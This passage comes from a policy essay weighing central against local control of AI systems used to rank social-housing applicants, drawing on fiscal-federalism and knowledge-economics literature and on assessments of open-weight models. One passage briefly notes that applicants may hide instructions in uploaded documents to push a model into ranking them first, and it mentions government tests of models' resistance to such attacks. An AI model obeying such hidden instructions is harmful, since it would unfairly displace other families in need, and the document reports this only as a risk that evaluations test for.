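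Someone assessing an AI system should therefore ask how much conflict shared control of it would create. Suppose the ministry's ranking system can hold a separate setting for each of the four towns, and a board of town representatives controls it, with a common budget for engineers and testing. The towns whose members control the board may get their problems fixed first. Even if the board is fair, every town may send a member who asks for costly adjustments because the other three will pay most of the bill. On the earlier numbers, the total loss is 1 under central control with full tailoring and 4 under local control. Conflict on the board would have to add more than 3 to the central loss before local control became the better choice again.

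Uniform rules can even protect the weaker district. Besley and Coate consider a legislature that may vary taxes as well as services by district. With *μ* = 1, the representative in power could take the other district's entire income, so local provision would be better at any level of spillover. They suspect this is why federations so often require uniform tax codes.

### What voters can see

Voters can punish bad government only if they notice it, and they notice more in some places than in others. *Centralization and Accountability* (Boffa, Piolatto and Ponzetto, 2013) models this difference. In the model, a politician divides a budget between public services and "rents", which may be stolen money or the comfort of not working hard. Some voters judge the politician's competence by the quality of services they see, while the rest vote on other grounds.

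In the model, the share of the budget that goes to rents is 1/(1 + *kθ*), where *θ* is the share of informed voters and *k* depends on the politician's patience and how much voters care about competence. More information reduces rents, but each increase reduces them by less than the last, because a closely watched politician expects little from future terms in office and so has less to lose by being voted out.

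Because of these diminishing returns, centralization lowers total rents whenever regions are unequally informed. Suppose *k* is 4, and 10 per cent of voters are informed in one region and 90 per cent in the other. Local politicians take 71 and 22 per cent of their budgets, an average of 47. Under a single central government, half of all voters are informed and the politician takes 33 per cent. The share taken falls by 38 percentage points in the badly informed region, which benefits from its neighbour's informed voters, and rises by 11 in the well-informed one.

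In this example, uniformity makes centralization worthwhile, although it counts against the centre in Oates's theorem. If the centre must provide the same services everywhere, each region gets services worth 67 per cent of its budget, compared with 29 and 78 per cent under the local governments. Boffa and colleagues prove that total welfare rises in this case, with the least informed regions gaining most. If the centre may treat regions differently, it spends in each region in proportion to the number of informed voters there. The services then split nine to one, and the badly informed region gets services worth only 13 per cent of its budget, less than its own government provided. Total welfare falls even though the politician takes less.

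The paper tests one prediction of the model with the Clean Air Act of 1970, which moved the regulation of pollution from American states and localities to a federal agency that set national standards. Emissions then fell faster, relative to earlier trends, in states with lower newspaper circulation, which the paper uses to measure how informed voters were. Because the paper compares each state with its own past trend, the result isn't explained just by some states having been dirtier to begin with. The result supports the claim about who gains from a uniform policy, but it doesn't show that the country as a whole gained.

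Other studies they cite fit both halves of the theory. Within American states, counties with better-informed voters received more than their share of discretionary New Deal money. In Italy, a 1998 reform moved academic hiring from the national level to individual universities. The quality of recruitment fell in provinces where few people read newspapers, and elsewhere it improved only marginally, if at all.

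Housing applicants in a town without a newspaper, an active opposition or a published error rate are unlikely to discover that a ranking system works badly. A national system with the same rules everywhere might serve them better, because people in other towns would expose its faults. If the ministry can retune the system town by town, that protection weakens, and engineers may focus on the towns that complain. This is a reason for the centre to set firm minimum standards, and for caution about letting it change each town's settings freely.

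### A tier in between

Most countries have a level of government between the towns and the centre, which the comparison so far has left out. Shani and Reingewertz, in *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities among national and subnational governments*, cite an OECD survey of 135 countries in which 72 per cent had at least two levels of government below the national one. Their model has local, regional and central tiers.

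The model's treatment of spillovers also applies to housing. When one of two neighbouring towns provides more of a service than the other, some of the other town's residents cross the boundary to use it. They still pay tax at home, while the town they visit bears the extra cost. A borough can protect itself against this by preferring applicants with four years' residence, as Havering does. In the model, a regional government can instead absorb the spillover by providing the service for both towns, at the average of what their residents want.

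Shani and Reingewertz find that regional provision is better when the spillover is large and the towns want similar things. If the towns want very different things, local provision is better regardless of the spillover. Savings from larger scale also favour a higher tier, but only if they outweigh the wider range of preferences it must serve. Oates's guideline, which he warns is not a firm principle, is to use the lowest level of government whose territory covers the benefits and costs.

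In the four-town example, if the towns wanting 2 and 4 are neighbours in one region and those wanting 6 and 8 are neighbours in another, the regions choose 3 and 7, and every town misses by 1. Assume that a regional system adds an error of 2, halfway between the central and local systems, and that families move only between neighbouring towns, so the coordination loss disappears. The total is then 3, which beats the towns' 4 and the centre's 6. If the town wanting 2 instead shares a region with the one wanting 8, both regions have to choose 5, and the total rises to 7. A middle tier is useful only where the places that affect one another also want similar things.

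Shani and Reingewertz also relax the usual assumption that residents of the same town agree. A council's preferred setting of 4 is then a compromise among residents, many of whom want 2 or 6. In the four-town example, this disagreement doesn't affect the comparison between central and local decisions, because with squared errors it adds the same amount to both totals. But the result should be described in terms of each town's average preference, since residents far from that average may be no better served by their own council than by the ministry.

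### What an assessor has to estimate

Applying the test to a real system requires the following quantities. The four-town example supplied three of them and left the rest out.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Evidence an assessor could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Local differences | 5 | Each council's criteria, stated before it has seen the ministry's, and the number of past applications that would have ended differently under each set |
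| Tailoring by the centre | None | Exceptions to national rules that the ministry already grants in similar programmes, and who can revoke them |
| Capability gap | 2 | Both systems' errors on the same cases, scored by the town's criteria |
| Coordination loss | 1 | Households that moved between towns and ranked low in each because the rules clashed |
| Cost savings at the centre | None | The full cost per case at each level, including checks and appeals |
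| Conflict at the centre | None | Who controls each town's settings, who pays for changes, and whose requests the ministry has met |
| Scrutiny at each level | Equal | Whether residents, journalists and auditors can find out how often the system is wrong |

Local differences are easy to overestimate. Two towns may rank households differently because their residents disagree, or only because they bought different models. Only the first is a reason to assign the decision locally, so the assessor should ask the councils for their criteria rather than infer them from what their systems do. The assessor can also underestimate local differences, because towns that have used the same national questionnaire for years may look more alike than they would choose to be.

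Estimating the coordination loss means finding out how much of it would remain without centralization. A matching grant, an agreement between neighbours or a regional body might remove most of it. Only the remainder, plus the cost of the grant or regional body, would then be a reason to move the decision to the centre. No single town's records will show the loss, because they cover only that town's refusal. Either the towns would have to pool their records, or the ministry would have to supply the estimate, even though it has an interest in the result.

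The quantities also need a common unit. The example added points on a setting, errors by a machine and harm to families who move as if one scale measured all of them. In practice the assessor might convert everything into the number of households who miss a home they should have had, weighted by how badly each one needed it. Squaring the errors was also a choice. It counts one town that misses by 3 as heavily as nine towns that each miss by 1, which gives towns with unusual wishes more weight than they would have if misses were scored in proportion to their size.

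Rough estimates are sometimes enough. With the other figures fixed, the four towns should keep the decision whenever the coordination loss is below 3, so an assessor who can show that the loss is between 0 and 2 does not need a more precise estimate. If the evidence shows only that the loss is between 1 and 5, the comparison is inconclusive, and the assessor has to settle the matter by the burden of proof.

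## Estimating what AI changes

In the four-town example, the ministry lost mainly because it gave every town the same setting. A central agency tends to do this partly because it has trouble learning what each place needs. *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Hayek (1945), makes the classic case that this trouble is permanent, because the knowledge a central planner would need never exists in one place. If AI lets a ministry gather that knowledge, the largest figure in the example changes.

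### Knowledge that stays local

Hayek, arguing against a planned economy, granted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But they would still not know "the particular circumstances of time and place", for example that a tramp steamer is about to sail half empty, which a shipper would know. These facts change daily and are useful only if the person who has them makes the decision or willingly helps whoever does. He thought statistics could not convey them to a planner, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in ways that matter to the decision.

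A housing officer may know that the lift in one block breaks down every winter. The ministry's table shows only that the block has a lift, so a sixth-floor flat there looks suitable for a wheelchair user.

AI weakens the point about statistics most. A language model can process the repair log and the caseworker's notes without anyone first reducing them to categories, but it still has no access to what nobody wrote down or to what changed this morning. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes where information resides from where the computing happens. Information is almost always dispersed through a population, while the computing can be anything from fully central to fully distributed. A bigger model at the ministry adds computing, but it can use only the dispersed information that someone in the town records and sends.

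Local decision-makers also need information about conditions elsewhere, which prices supply in a market. When tin becomes scarce, Hayek explains, its users need to know only that it costs more. Social housing has no price from which a borough could learn that a family in the next borough needs a flat more. Hayek's argument therefore supports local government less strongly than it supports markets. It explains why local officials know things the ministry doesn't, but towns have no equivalent of prices to coordinate their separate decisions. A town hall is also a small central authority to its own residents, who know many things its officials don't.

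For Hayek, the choice between central and decentralized planning depended on whether it is easier to give one authority everyone's knowledge or to give each person the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans to everyone else's. AI could make both easier, and economists disagree about which it will help more.

### Headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect the main effect to be centralization. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café franchise and the managers of two of its cafés. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and finally they divide the proceeds. Because each receives only part of what their effort adds, they all do too little, and the best ownership arrangement is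 the one that gets them to do more.

They divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory. Imagine the three arriving in random order, with each paid whatever their arrival adds, and average over all the possible orders. The managers cannot do business with each other unless headquarters takes part. A manager arrives last in one case out of three, and completes the whole firm. In one case out of six the manager arrives second, just after headquarters. In the remaining half of cases headquarters has yet to arrive, so the manager has only what they can produce alone. A manager's reward for a little more effort is therefore

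⅓ × (its value in the whole firm) + ⅙ × (its value with headquarters) + ½ × (its value alone).

The first term is the same whoever owns the cafés, so the comparison depends on the other two. Let *v* be what the extra effort adds when a manager and headquarters run that manager's café together.

If the managers own their cafés, the second term is *v*/6. A manager working alone can realise a share *α* of *v*, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call local autonomy, so the third term is *αv*/2. If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager alone has nothing to work with and the third term is zero. But headquarters and one manager now have two cafés between them, and running the two jointly multiplies the value of effort by a coordination multiplier *λ*, which is at least 1. The second term becomes *λv*/6. Managers therefore work harder under central ownership when

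*λ*/6 > 1/6 + *α*/2, or *λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

Headquarters has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone (*α* = 0.2), the multiplier *λ* has to exceed 1.6 to meet the condition. If a manager could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination meets it. Central ownership can also be better at a lower *λ* if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

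The gain from coordination comes partly from simpler communication. Thirty cafés need 30 links if each deals only with headquarters, but 870 (counting each direction separately) if they all deal with one another.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add local knowledge. Suppose a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, which the manager cannot pass on to anyone else. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager is present, it can run only one of them. The multiplier drops out of the second term, and owning the cafés no longer gives headquarters any extra reason to invest. The managers, however, have still lost what they could have earned alone. Local ownership is now better however large *λ* is, which is Hayek's conclusion restated in terms of incentives.

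The last step is to let AI make the knowledge transferable. Each café can then be transferred together with its knowledge, and the original condition applies again. In support, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to software that digitises archives, systems that learn experts' working habits from transcripts, and models that find patterns no person could list. With sales data from every till, Walmart's head office may now know more about a shop's customers than its shopkeeper does.

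In this model, making knowledge transferable only removes an obstacle to centralization. Whether to centralize then depends on *λ* and *α*. If one town's housing decisions barely affect another's, the ministry's ability to read every file is a poor reason to move those decisions to the ministry.

### How much the centre can process

Knowledge that reaches the centre is useless if nobody there has time to consider it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig capture this with a version of the model that has *N* similar managers and a headquarters able to process only *K* of their cafés. The gain from coordination applies only to those *K*, and the sufficient condition becomes

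*λ* > (*N*/*K*)[1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

With thirty cafés and *α* at 0.2, the multiplier has to exceed about 1.2 if headquarters can process all thirty, but about 3.6 if it can process only ten. AI raises *K* because models can take in hundreds of pages or more at once and search far larger collections for the relevant facts, and the price of doing both keeps falling.

Counting cafés doesn't account for delay. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) reviews older models of organisations in which the time spent computing limits the use of recent information. A ministry that re-ranks every applicant overnight will not know about a flat that fell vacant at noon until the next ranking. This delay may hardly matter when the ministry is assigning a permanent tenancy, but it matters a good deal to a family that needs a bed tonight.

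### Shops and exceptions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their early evidence largely from retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system, a program built from explicit rules, to tell each store when to mix dough and which varieties to bake. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder. Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to choose what each store stocked and how much of it.

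Both cases show decisions moving to the centre, but they also count against the assumption that central decisions are uniform. Walmart's replenishment orders differed from store to store. With good enough data, the centre tailored its decisions while keeping the authority to make them, which Oates's definition of central provision rules out.

The broader statistics are weaker evidence because they measure the size of firms, and a large firm may leave many decisions to its branches. The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent, and firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave for future research the question of whether firms that adopt AI go on to centralize their decisions.

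Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss reasons why some decisions might stay local. People still notice things in person that no record contains, such as hesitation in someone's voice. Distance causes delays, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. Privacy law may prevent anyone from pooling the data, and the public may want a human judge to pass sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, though they acknowledge that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods.

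Another of their exceptions, unusual cases with little data behind them, matters more for housing than it may seem. A model is most likely to misjudge a family whose circumstances resemble nobody else's. But this doesn't clearly favour the town, because a combination of illness, debt and threats that one town sees once in ten years may reach the ministry every month. The officer has an advantage only if they meet the family.

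### Knowledge can also move down

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as well weaken headquarters. A franchise's head office also has tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while many decisions in its cafés already follow a written manual. If AI makes tacit knowledge transferable, the café owner may gain more than headquarters. An independent restaurant could forecast demand, manage its stock and analyse its customers with methods that once required a large company.

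Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge can flow down as well as up, but they think centralization will still be more attractive where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb answers that independent businesses can coordinate too. Online marketplaces such as Shopify and Amazon's give small sellers tools for payments and logistics but leave business decisions to the sellers.

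Goldfarb also expects AI to make individuals more capable. In one experiment he cites, individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. He expects access to spread quickly, as it did with personal computers and the internet. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. Goldfarb finds no reason in the other paper to expect transformative AI to spread less widely, as long as several developers compete and regulators allow open models.

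In the café model, know-how that flows down raises *α*, because a manager can do more alone. If *α* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the multiplier that guarantees a central advantage rises from 1.6 to 2.8. A marketplace that coordinates independent owners has a similar effect, since central ownership then adds less coordination. The disagreement is therefore about how large *λ* and *α* are, which neither paper measures. AI could raise *λ* in one industry and *α* in another.

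Marketplaces are a less convincing example of decentralization than Goldfarb suggests. A seller who depends on Shopify still makes the business decisions, but Shopify sets the terms and can change them, so some authority has moved to the platform. Figures on AI use are also weak evidence of skill, since a town clerk with a chatbot cannot do everything a city's data team can. Both papers cite the prediction that one person with AI will someday run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take it as a sign of centralization and Goldfarb as possible decentralization, so it does little to settle which is more likely.

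Goldfarb leaves open whether decentralization would be good, since it could fragment public debate and give more people the means to mount cyberattacks. If thirty towns each ran their own system, every one of those systems would also have to be secured.

### From firms to governments

Both papers are about firms, and Goldfarb has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about socialism and command economies from such a model. Some of the model still applies to towns and ministries. Local autonomy, *α*, becomes the share of its effort that a town could turn into better housing decisions without the ministry's help. The coordination multiplier, *λ*, becomes the gain from deciding several towns' cases together. It may be large for the few flats adapted for wheelchairs, where the right family may live two boroughs away, and close to 1 for an ordinary two-bedroom flat. A single housing service may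 therefore need to assign these two kinds of decision to different levels of government.

The bargaining between café managers and headquarters doesn't carry over to town government. The managers and headquarters choose the ownership arrangement that gives them the most to share, and then share it. A legislature assigns a town its powers, but nobody pays the town's officers a share of the benefit, and a council that does its job well gains votes at most. The effect on effort probably still holds, though more weakly, much as the agent in Aghion and Tirole's model gathers less information when the principal interferes more.

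A firm can also add up its results in money, but no total will settle residents' disagreement about what a housing list is for. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) argues that ethically relevant knowledge in software companies is as scattered as commercial knowledge, but nothing like the price system brings it together. A developer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but think of this only as a technical trade-off. A ministry that collects every town's files could likewise hold a fact without anyone there recognising that it matters.

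The café model also assumes that transferable knowledge is passed on accurately, but governments often have reason to distort what they tell one another. *Information transmission within federal fiscal architectures* (Dreher, Gehring and colleagues, 2016) models this problem and finds that the quality of communication depends on how far the two levels of government's interests conflict and on which level controls the degree of decentralization. The paper's data on countries' choices also fit the prediction that it matters which level's private information is more important, though the results differ between federal and unitary states.

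The four towns show how such a conflict can make the information unreliable. Suppose the ministry starts from a setting of 5 and moves a third of the way towards whatever a town requests. A town that wants 4 has to request 2 to get it. The ministry then can't distinguish it from a town that really wants 2. If the ministry notices and discounts every request, it also penalises honest towns.

A central AI system might get around this by working from case files and ignoring the town's requests. But town officers write those files, and once they know the ministry's system will use them to set their town's priorities, they have a reason to write them in a way that influences the result.

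In *The Smarter State?*, Agrawal and Fox (2026) expect AI to loosen old limits on information and administration in government finance while strengthening economies of scale. Larger jurisdictions with more data may benefit most. This only partly supports centralization, because a large city gains over a small town just as a state gains over both. They also conclude that AI makes cooperation between states more valuable, since states that pool their data can gain scale without a federal takeover. In their view, AI reinforces the familiar trade-offs of fiscal federalism.

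Examples from American government point towards both centralization and local control. In June 2026, the think tank ITIF urged states to replace isolated AI pilots with statewide deployment, and praised five states for their centralized testing programmes. New America's *Making AI Work for the Public* (2025) describes a community group in Boston's Dorchester neighbourhood that had tired of the city government's misperceptions and built an AI tool to present its own picture of the area. The group's work suggests that local knowledge also exists below the level of city government.

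### A simulated planner

A simulation can put central and local decision-makers in the same world. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) simulated 150 industries in ten regions ("polycentric" means having several independent centres of decision). A central planner estimated demand with an average error of about 3 per cent, calculated what every industry had to produce to meet it, and gave priority to essential goods. Two kinds of market, with 140 firms and prices that adjusted over ten rounds, faced the same demand. A separate program scored the results on eleven kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality, corruption and violations of rights.

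The planner beat both markets in all ten worlds and under every weighting of the harms that was tried. Its average loss was 0.102, against 0.268 for the better market and 0.307 for the other. A search for conditions that would make the planner lose found none.

As Fernández Salguero explains, much of this advantage was built in. The program assigned firms to industries at random and allowed no new ones to enter, so in a typical world about 41 per cent of industries had no firm, while the planner supplied every industry. The code also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. The planner received an average of the hidden local information in each region, the information that Hayek doubted any planner could collect.

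The simulation also did not test polycentric planning, despite its title. The regions made no decisions, held no budgets and could not appeal against the planner's targets. It therefore offers no evidence on whether towns or a ministry should control an AI system.

Two of the smaller tests are more useful. The program solved the production equations for 2,600 industries in less than a hundredth of a second, so calculation does not limit a central planner. In another test, people exaggerated their needs to get more, and an audit caught 91 per cent of them. The penalties made lying unprofitable on average, but the auditor had an independent signal that was close to the truth and that nobody could corrupt. A ministry lacks such a signal if it checks a town's claims against the town's own files.

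### The four towns again

In the original example, the average loss was 6 under the ministry and 4 under the towns. Suppose AI now lets the ministry tailor its decisions, which cuts the loss from ignoring local differences by 60 per cent, from 5 to 2. Suppose also that the towns later obtain better systems, which cut their error from 3 to 1.2.

| Average loss per town | Original figures | Ministry tailors | Towns' systems improve too |
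|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry: local differences | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Ministry: system's own error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Ministry: total** | **6** | **3** | **3** |
| Towns: system's own error | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Towns: coordination loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Towns: total** | **4** | **4** | **2.2** |
| Lower total | Towns | Ministry | Towns |

The answer changes twice although the towns want exactly what they wanted before. If *t* is the share of the loss from local differences that the ministry can tailor away, the towns should keep the decision as long as

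5(1 − *t*) > capability gap + coordination loss.

With the original gap of 2, the ministry does better once *t* passes 40 per cent. After the towns' systems improve, the gap falls to 0.2 and *t* must pass 76 per cent. An assessor can therefore tell little from an improvement on one side without knowing what has changed on the other.

A reduction of 60 per cent also requires the ministry to move each setting only about 37 per cent of the way from 5 towards the town's wish, because the example squares each miss. Some of the coordination loss would probably return as the settings spread out. If it grew in proportion to the spread, it would add about 0.4, bringing the ministry's total to 3.4, which is still below the towns' original 4.

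The averages again hide differences between towns. When the ministry tailors, the towns that want 4 and 6 lose only 1.4 each. The towns that want 2 and 8 lose 4.6 each, more than the 4 they would lose on their own, so they would have reason to object even though the ministry's average loss is lower.

Better models for everyone favour the towns in this example. If the ministry's error also fell by 60 per cent, to 0.4, its total would be 2.4, still slightly above the towns' 2.2. If both errors vanished, the ministry would lose 2 points and the towns 1. The choice would then depend only on whether the remaining local differences outweighed the coordination loss. This assumes that the towns can obtain the better systems and run them properly.

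An assessor should also estimate the figures for the whole period until the next review, because the ministry and the towns may improve at different times. Suppose the ministry learns to tailor a year before the towns' systems improve. An assessment based on that year alone would favour the ministry. But over five years the towns' losses would total 12.8 (one year at 4 and four at 2.2), against 15 under the ministry. Moving the decision up to the ministry for the first year and then back would reduce the total to 11.8, so it is worth doing only if the two moves together add less than 1 point of losses and the ministry would actually give the decision back.

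The hardest figure to estimate is *t*, because it depends on what the ministry can know and what it is willing to do with that knowledge. Political pressure for equal treatment may limit its willingness, and the exceptions it has already granted are better evidence of that willingness than a demonstration of its software.

The assessor could test what the ministry can know by having officers work from its list for a month and note their reason each time they depart from it. The assessor would then check whether each reason was already in the files. If it usually was, a central system could have found it too. If it usually wasn't, Hayek's argument still holds for that office. Officers who know what the test is for may start leaving things out of the files, so the assessor should check their reasons against files written before the test was announced.

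## Checking whether a lower level can run its own system

In the four-town example, the towns won the decision back only because they obtained better systems and could run them properly. To find out whether a real town could do the same, an assessor must check whether it has a good enough model, the computing power to run it, the data the model needs to read, staff who can configure and test it, and the right to refuse or delay the supplier's changes. The town needs that right because a new model may rank the same families differently, and the town should find that out before anyone loses a flat.

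### Three arrangements

A town can use a system that central government runs. It can instead send its files to a commercial model whose supplier keeps the trained parameters private (a closed model). Or it can download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, and run it on its own machines or ones it shares with other towns.

| What the town needs | Central government's system | Commercial model over the internet | Open-weight model on local or shared machines |
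|---|---|---|---|
| A good enough model | Whatever the ministry has chosen, possibly the best | The best closed models on sale | About three to eight months behind the best |
| Computing power | The ministry provides it | The supplier provides it and charges by use | The town or its partners rent or buy it |
| Data | Files go to the ministry | Files go to the supplier | Files stay where the town or its partners put them |
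| Staff | People who can check the ministry's work | People who can configure and test | The same, plus engineers to run and secure the machines |
| Refusing or delaying a change | Only if the law or an agreement allows it | Until the supplier withdraws the old version | For as long as the town likes |

The open-weight model is strongest on the last row. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists two benefits of such models among others: they can be hosted privately, and providers can't change or withdraw a model already in use. A commercial contract can promise notice of a change, but once the supplier stops running the old version, the town has no copy to fall back on. With an open-weight model, the town keeps its own copy, but nobody else will repair it.

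A small town is most likely to fail on the staffing row. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an idea of the work involved. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on cloud servers with high-end data-centre chips. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that neither the compression nor a wrong setting had damaged the model. On mathematics tests, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. A detail like that could decide whether a town reaches a required 90 per cent accuracy, and a council without staff who could find the problem would blame the model.

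Larger governments are often weak at testing too. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) found that few American states had a systematic way to evaluate the public value of their AI systems. An assessor who marks a town down for not testing its system should therefore ask for the ministry's test results as well.

### The lag and the bill

On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months between January and May. CAISI estimated longer lags, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, about eight months behind in April and rating GLM-5.2, released in June, level with a closed model from the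 previous December.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On CAISI's own unpublished test, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the questions can leak into its training data. For a town's purposes, its own unpublished old housing cases are a better test than any leaderboard.

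Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. At developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a test run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a model needs 20,000 tokens to assess one housing application, a thousand applications would cost $17, $9 or 24 cents at those rates. Comparing the thousand households in pairs, the method used in the St. Louis experiment, is far more expensive. Covering 40 per cent of possible pairs takes about 200,000 comparisons, which at 40,000 tokens each would cost about $6,800, $3,700 or $95. These figures are rough, because the price depends on how much of the text the model reads and how much it writes, but even the highest is small compared with an officer's salary.

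Those are prices for running a model on someone else's machines. A town that runs its own pays for the machines whether or not they are busy. If a server and an engineer to maintain it cost $150,000 a year (an invented figure), a town with a thousand applications a year pays $150 for each. If thirty such towns split the cost, they pay $5 per application. A town that can accept the performance of an older model may need much less equipment, because, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics chips match the best models from a year or less earlier.

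### Fixed standards and adversaries

Let *c*(*t*) be the ability of the best closed model in month *t*. If the best open-weight model is always *L* months behind, its ability is *c*(*t* − *L*). When a task requires a fixed level of ability, the open-weight model reaches that level *L* months after the closed one, so the town waits a few months, only once, before both models are good enough.

If an adversary uses the best model available, the level the town needs is *c*(*t*), which keeps rising. The town falls short by *c*(*t*) − *c*(*t* − *L*), however long it waits. If ability doubles every *d* months, the closed model is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*.

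Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) allows a rough comparison of open and closed models by the length of task they complete half the time. Open models lag by 4.4 months and that length doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If it doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long, so the gap in task length can widen even when the lag stays constant. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, adds that either kind can do a job that takes a person less than eight hours. This is encouraging for Havering, whose caseworkers need about three hours to match households to a property, but a housing list requires a success rate far above half.

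CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show both patterns. The model scored 91 per cent on graduate-level science questions, where the best closed model scored 96, and 99 per cent against 100 on a school mathematics competition. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, it scored 21 per cent against 57. Later open-weight models may catch up on that test because it uses a fixed set of flaws, but real attackers will have moved on to newer flaws and models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was similarly uneven. In July 2026, it tied one of OpenAI's leading models in a general ranking of text answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). That month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tasks.

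If the ministry always runs the best closed model, the comparative reading of subsidiarity puts the ministry in the adversary's position, and the lag counts against the town at every review. On the threshold reading, the lag counts against the town only for the first few months. The difference between the two systems may become too small to measure as both approach 100 per cent, but until then, which reading applies matters more to the town than which model it runs.

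Most of the work on a housing list has a fixed standard, but some of it involves adversaries. Someone may forge a medical letter, or hide instructions in an uploaded document to make the model put an applicant first. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against hidden instructions, and no publicly known method succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as American closed ones. Attackers may also target the server. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

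AISI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the gap had not narrowed further by October 2026. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare. A town that relies on an open-weight model for its defence gives up that head start. It could reasonably use an open-weight model to rank applicants and leave security and forgery detection to a shared or central team that uses closed models.

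### Depending on foreign models

A town that avoids depending on a ministry may end up depending on a foreign company. Axios reported in July 2026 that Chinese companies led in open-weight models and that American AI companies were lobbying the US government against such models. By September, according to Mozilla, the government had debated a ban and declined to impose one.

A future ban would leave the town's copy in place but could make it illegal to use. By Raschka's figures, moving from Kimi to Amazon's Ergo would add 84 days to the lag, which is a small loss for a task with a fixed standard. Testing and configuring the replacement would be a larger burden, so a town that uses a Chinese model should keep a second model tested and ready.

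Security is the other concern. NIST lists looking for vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries as one of CAISI's tasks. Running the model on local machines keeps residents' files away from its developer, but it doesn't remove anything that training put into the model. The town can't inspect the training either. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open-weight releases and found none with the information about training data that the formal definition of open source requires. The town also can't assume that the central government has checked the model. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly didn't cover open ones in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

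In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A small state can therefore have a model it can inspect in full, if it accepts that the model may be less capable than the leading ones.

### What towns can share

A small town can get most of what it lacks by sharing with other public agencies. The best-known example is the GovAI Coalition, which San José in California founded in November 2023 with about 50 public agencies. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, the idea came up while the city was asking companies for more information about privacy and data use in their products. A supplier can ignore one city's questions more easily than the same questions from hundreds of customers.

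Andrews (2026) reported in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* that the GovAI Coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies by April 2026. The coalition publishes policy templates and a standard factsheet about AI products. By its own count, its results up to August 2025 included agency policies based on the templates, more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts submitted by members, and more than 50 shared examples of government uses. These numbers show that agencies found the material useful, but they don't measure whether anyone's AI system became more accurate, as a test of competence would.

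Shared testing would help more with that. A small town may not have the roughly 700 cases needed to measure accuracy precisely, but ten towns could supply 70 each. The result would be the model's average accuracy across the ten towns, so a town with unusual criteria would still need to test the model on its own cases. If the towns also shared criteria, they would give up the part of the decision that self-government protects best.

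A shared body also needs someone to control it. San José's council voted in April 2026 to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit, with a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation to fund the change. ArcaMax reports that board members will serve as individuals, with no seats reserved for particular cities. That is fine for an organisation that publishes templates. But if the coalition ran the model that ranked a town's applicants, the town would have given real authority to a board it couldn't appoint. Towns that share machines should therefore specify in their agreement who may change the model, and let each town keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

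### Losing the skill

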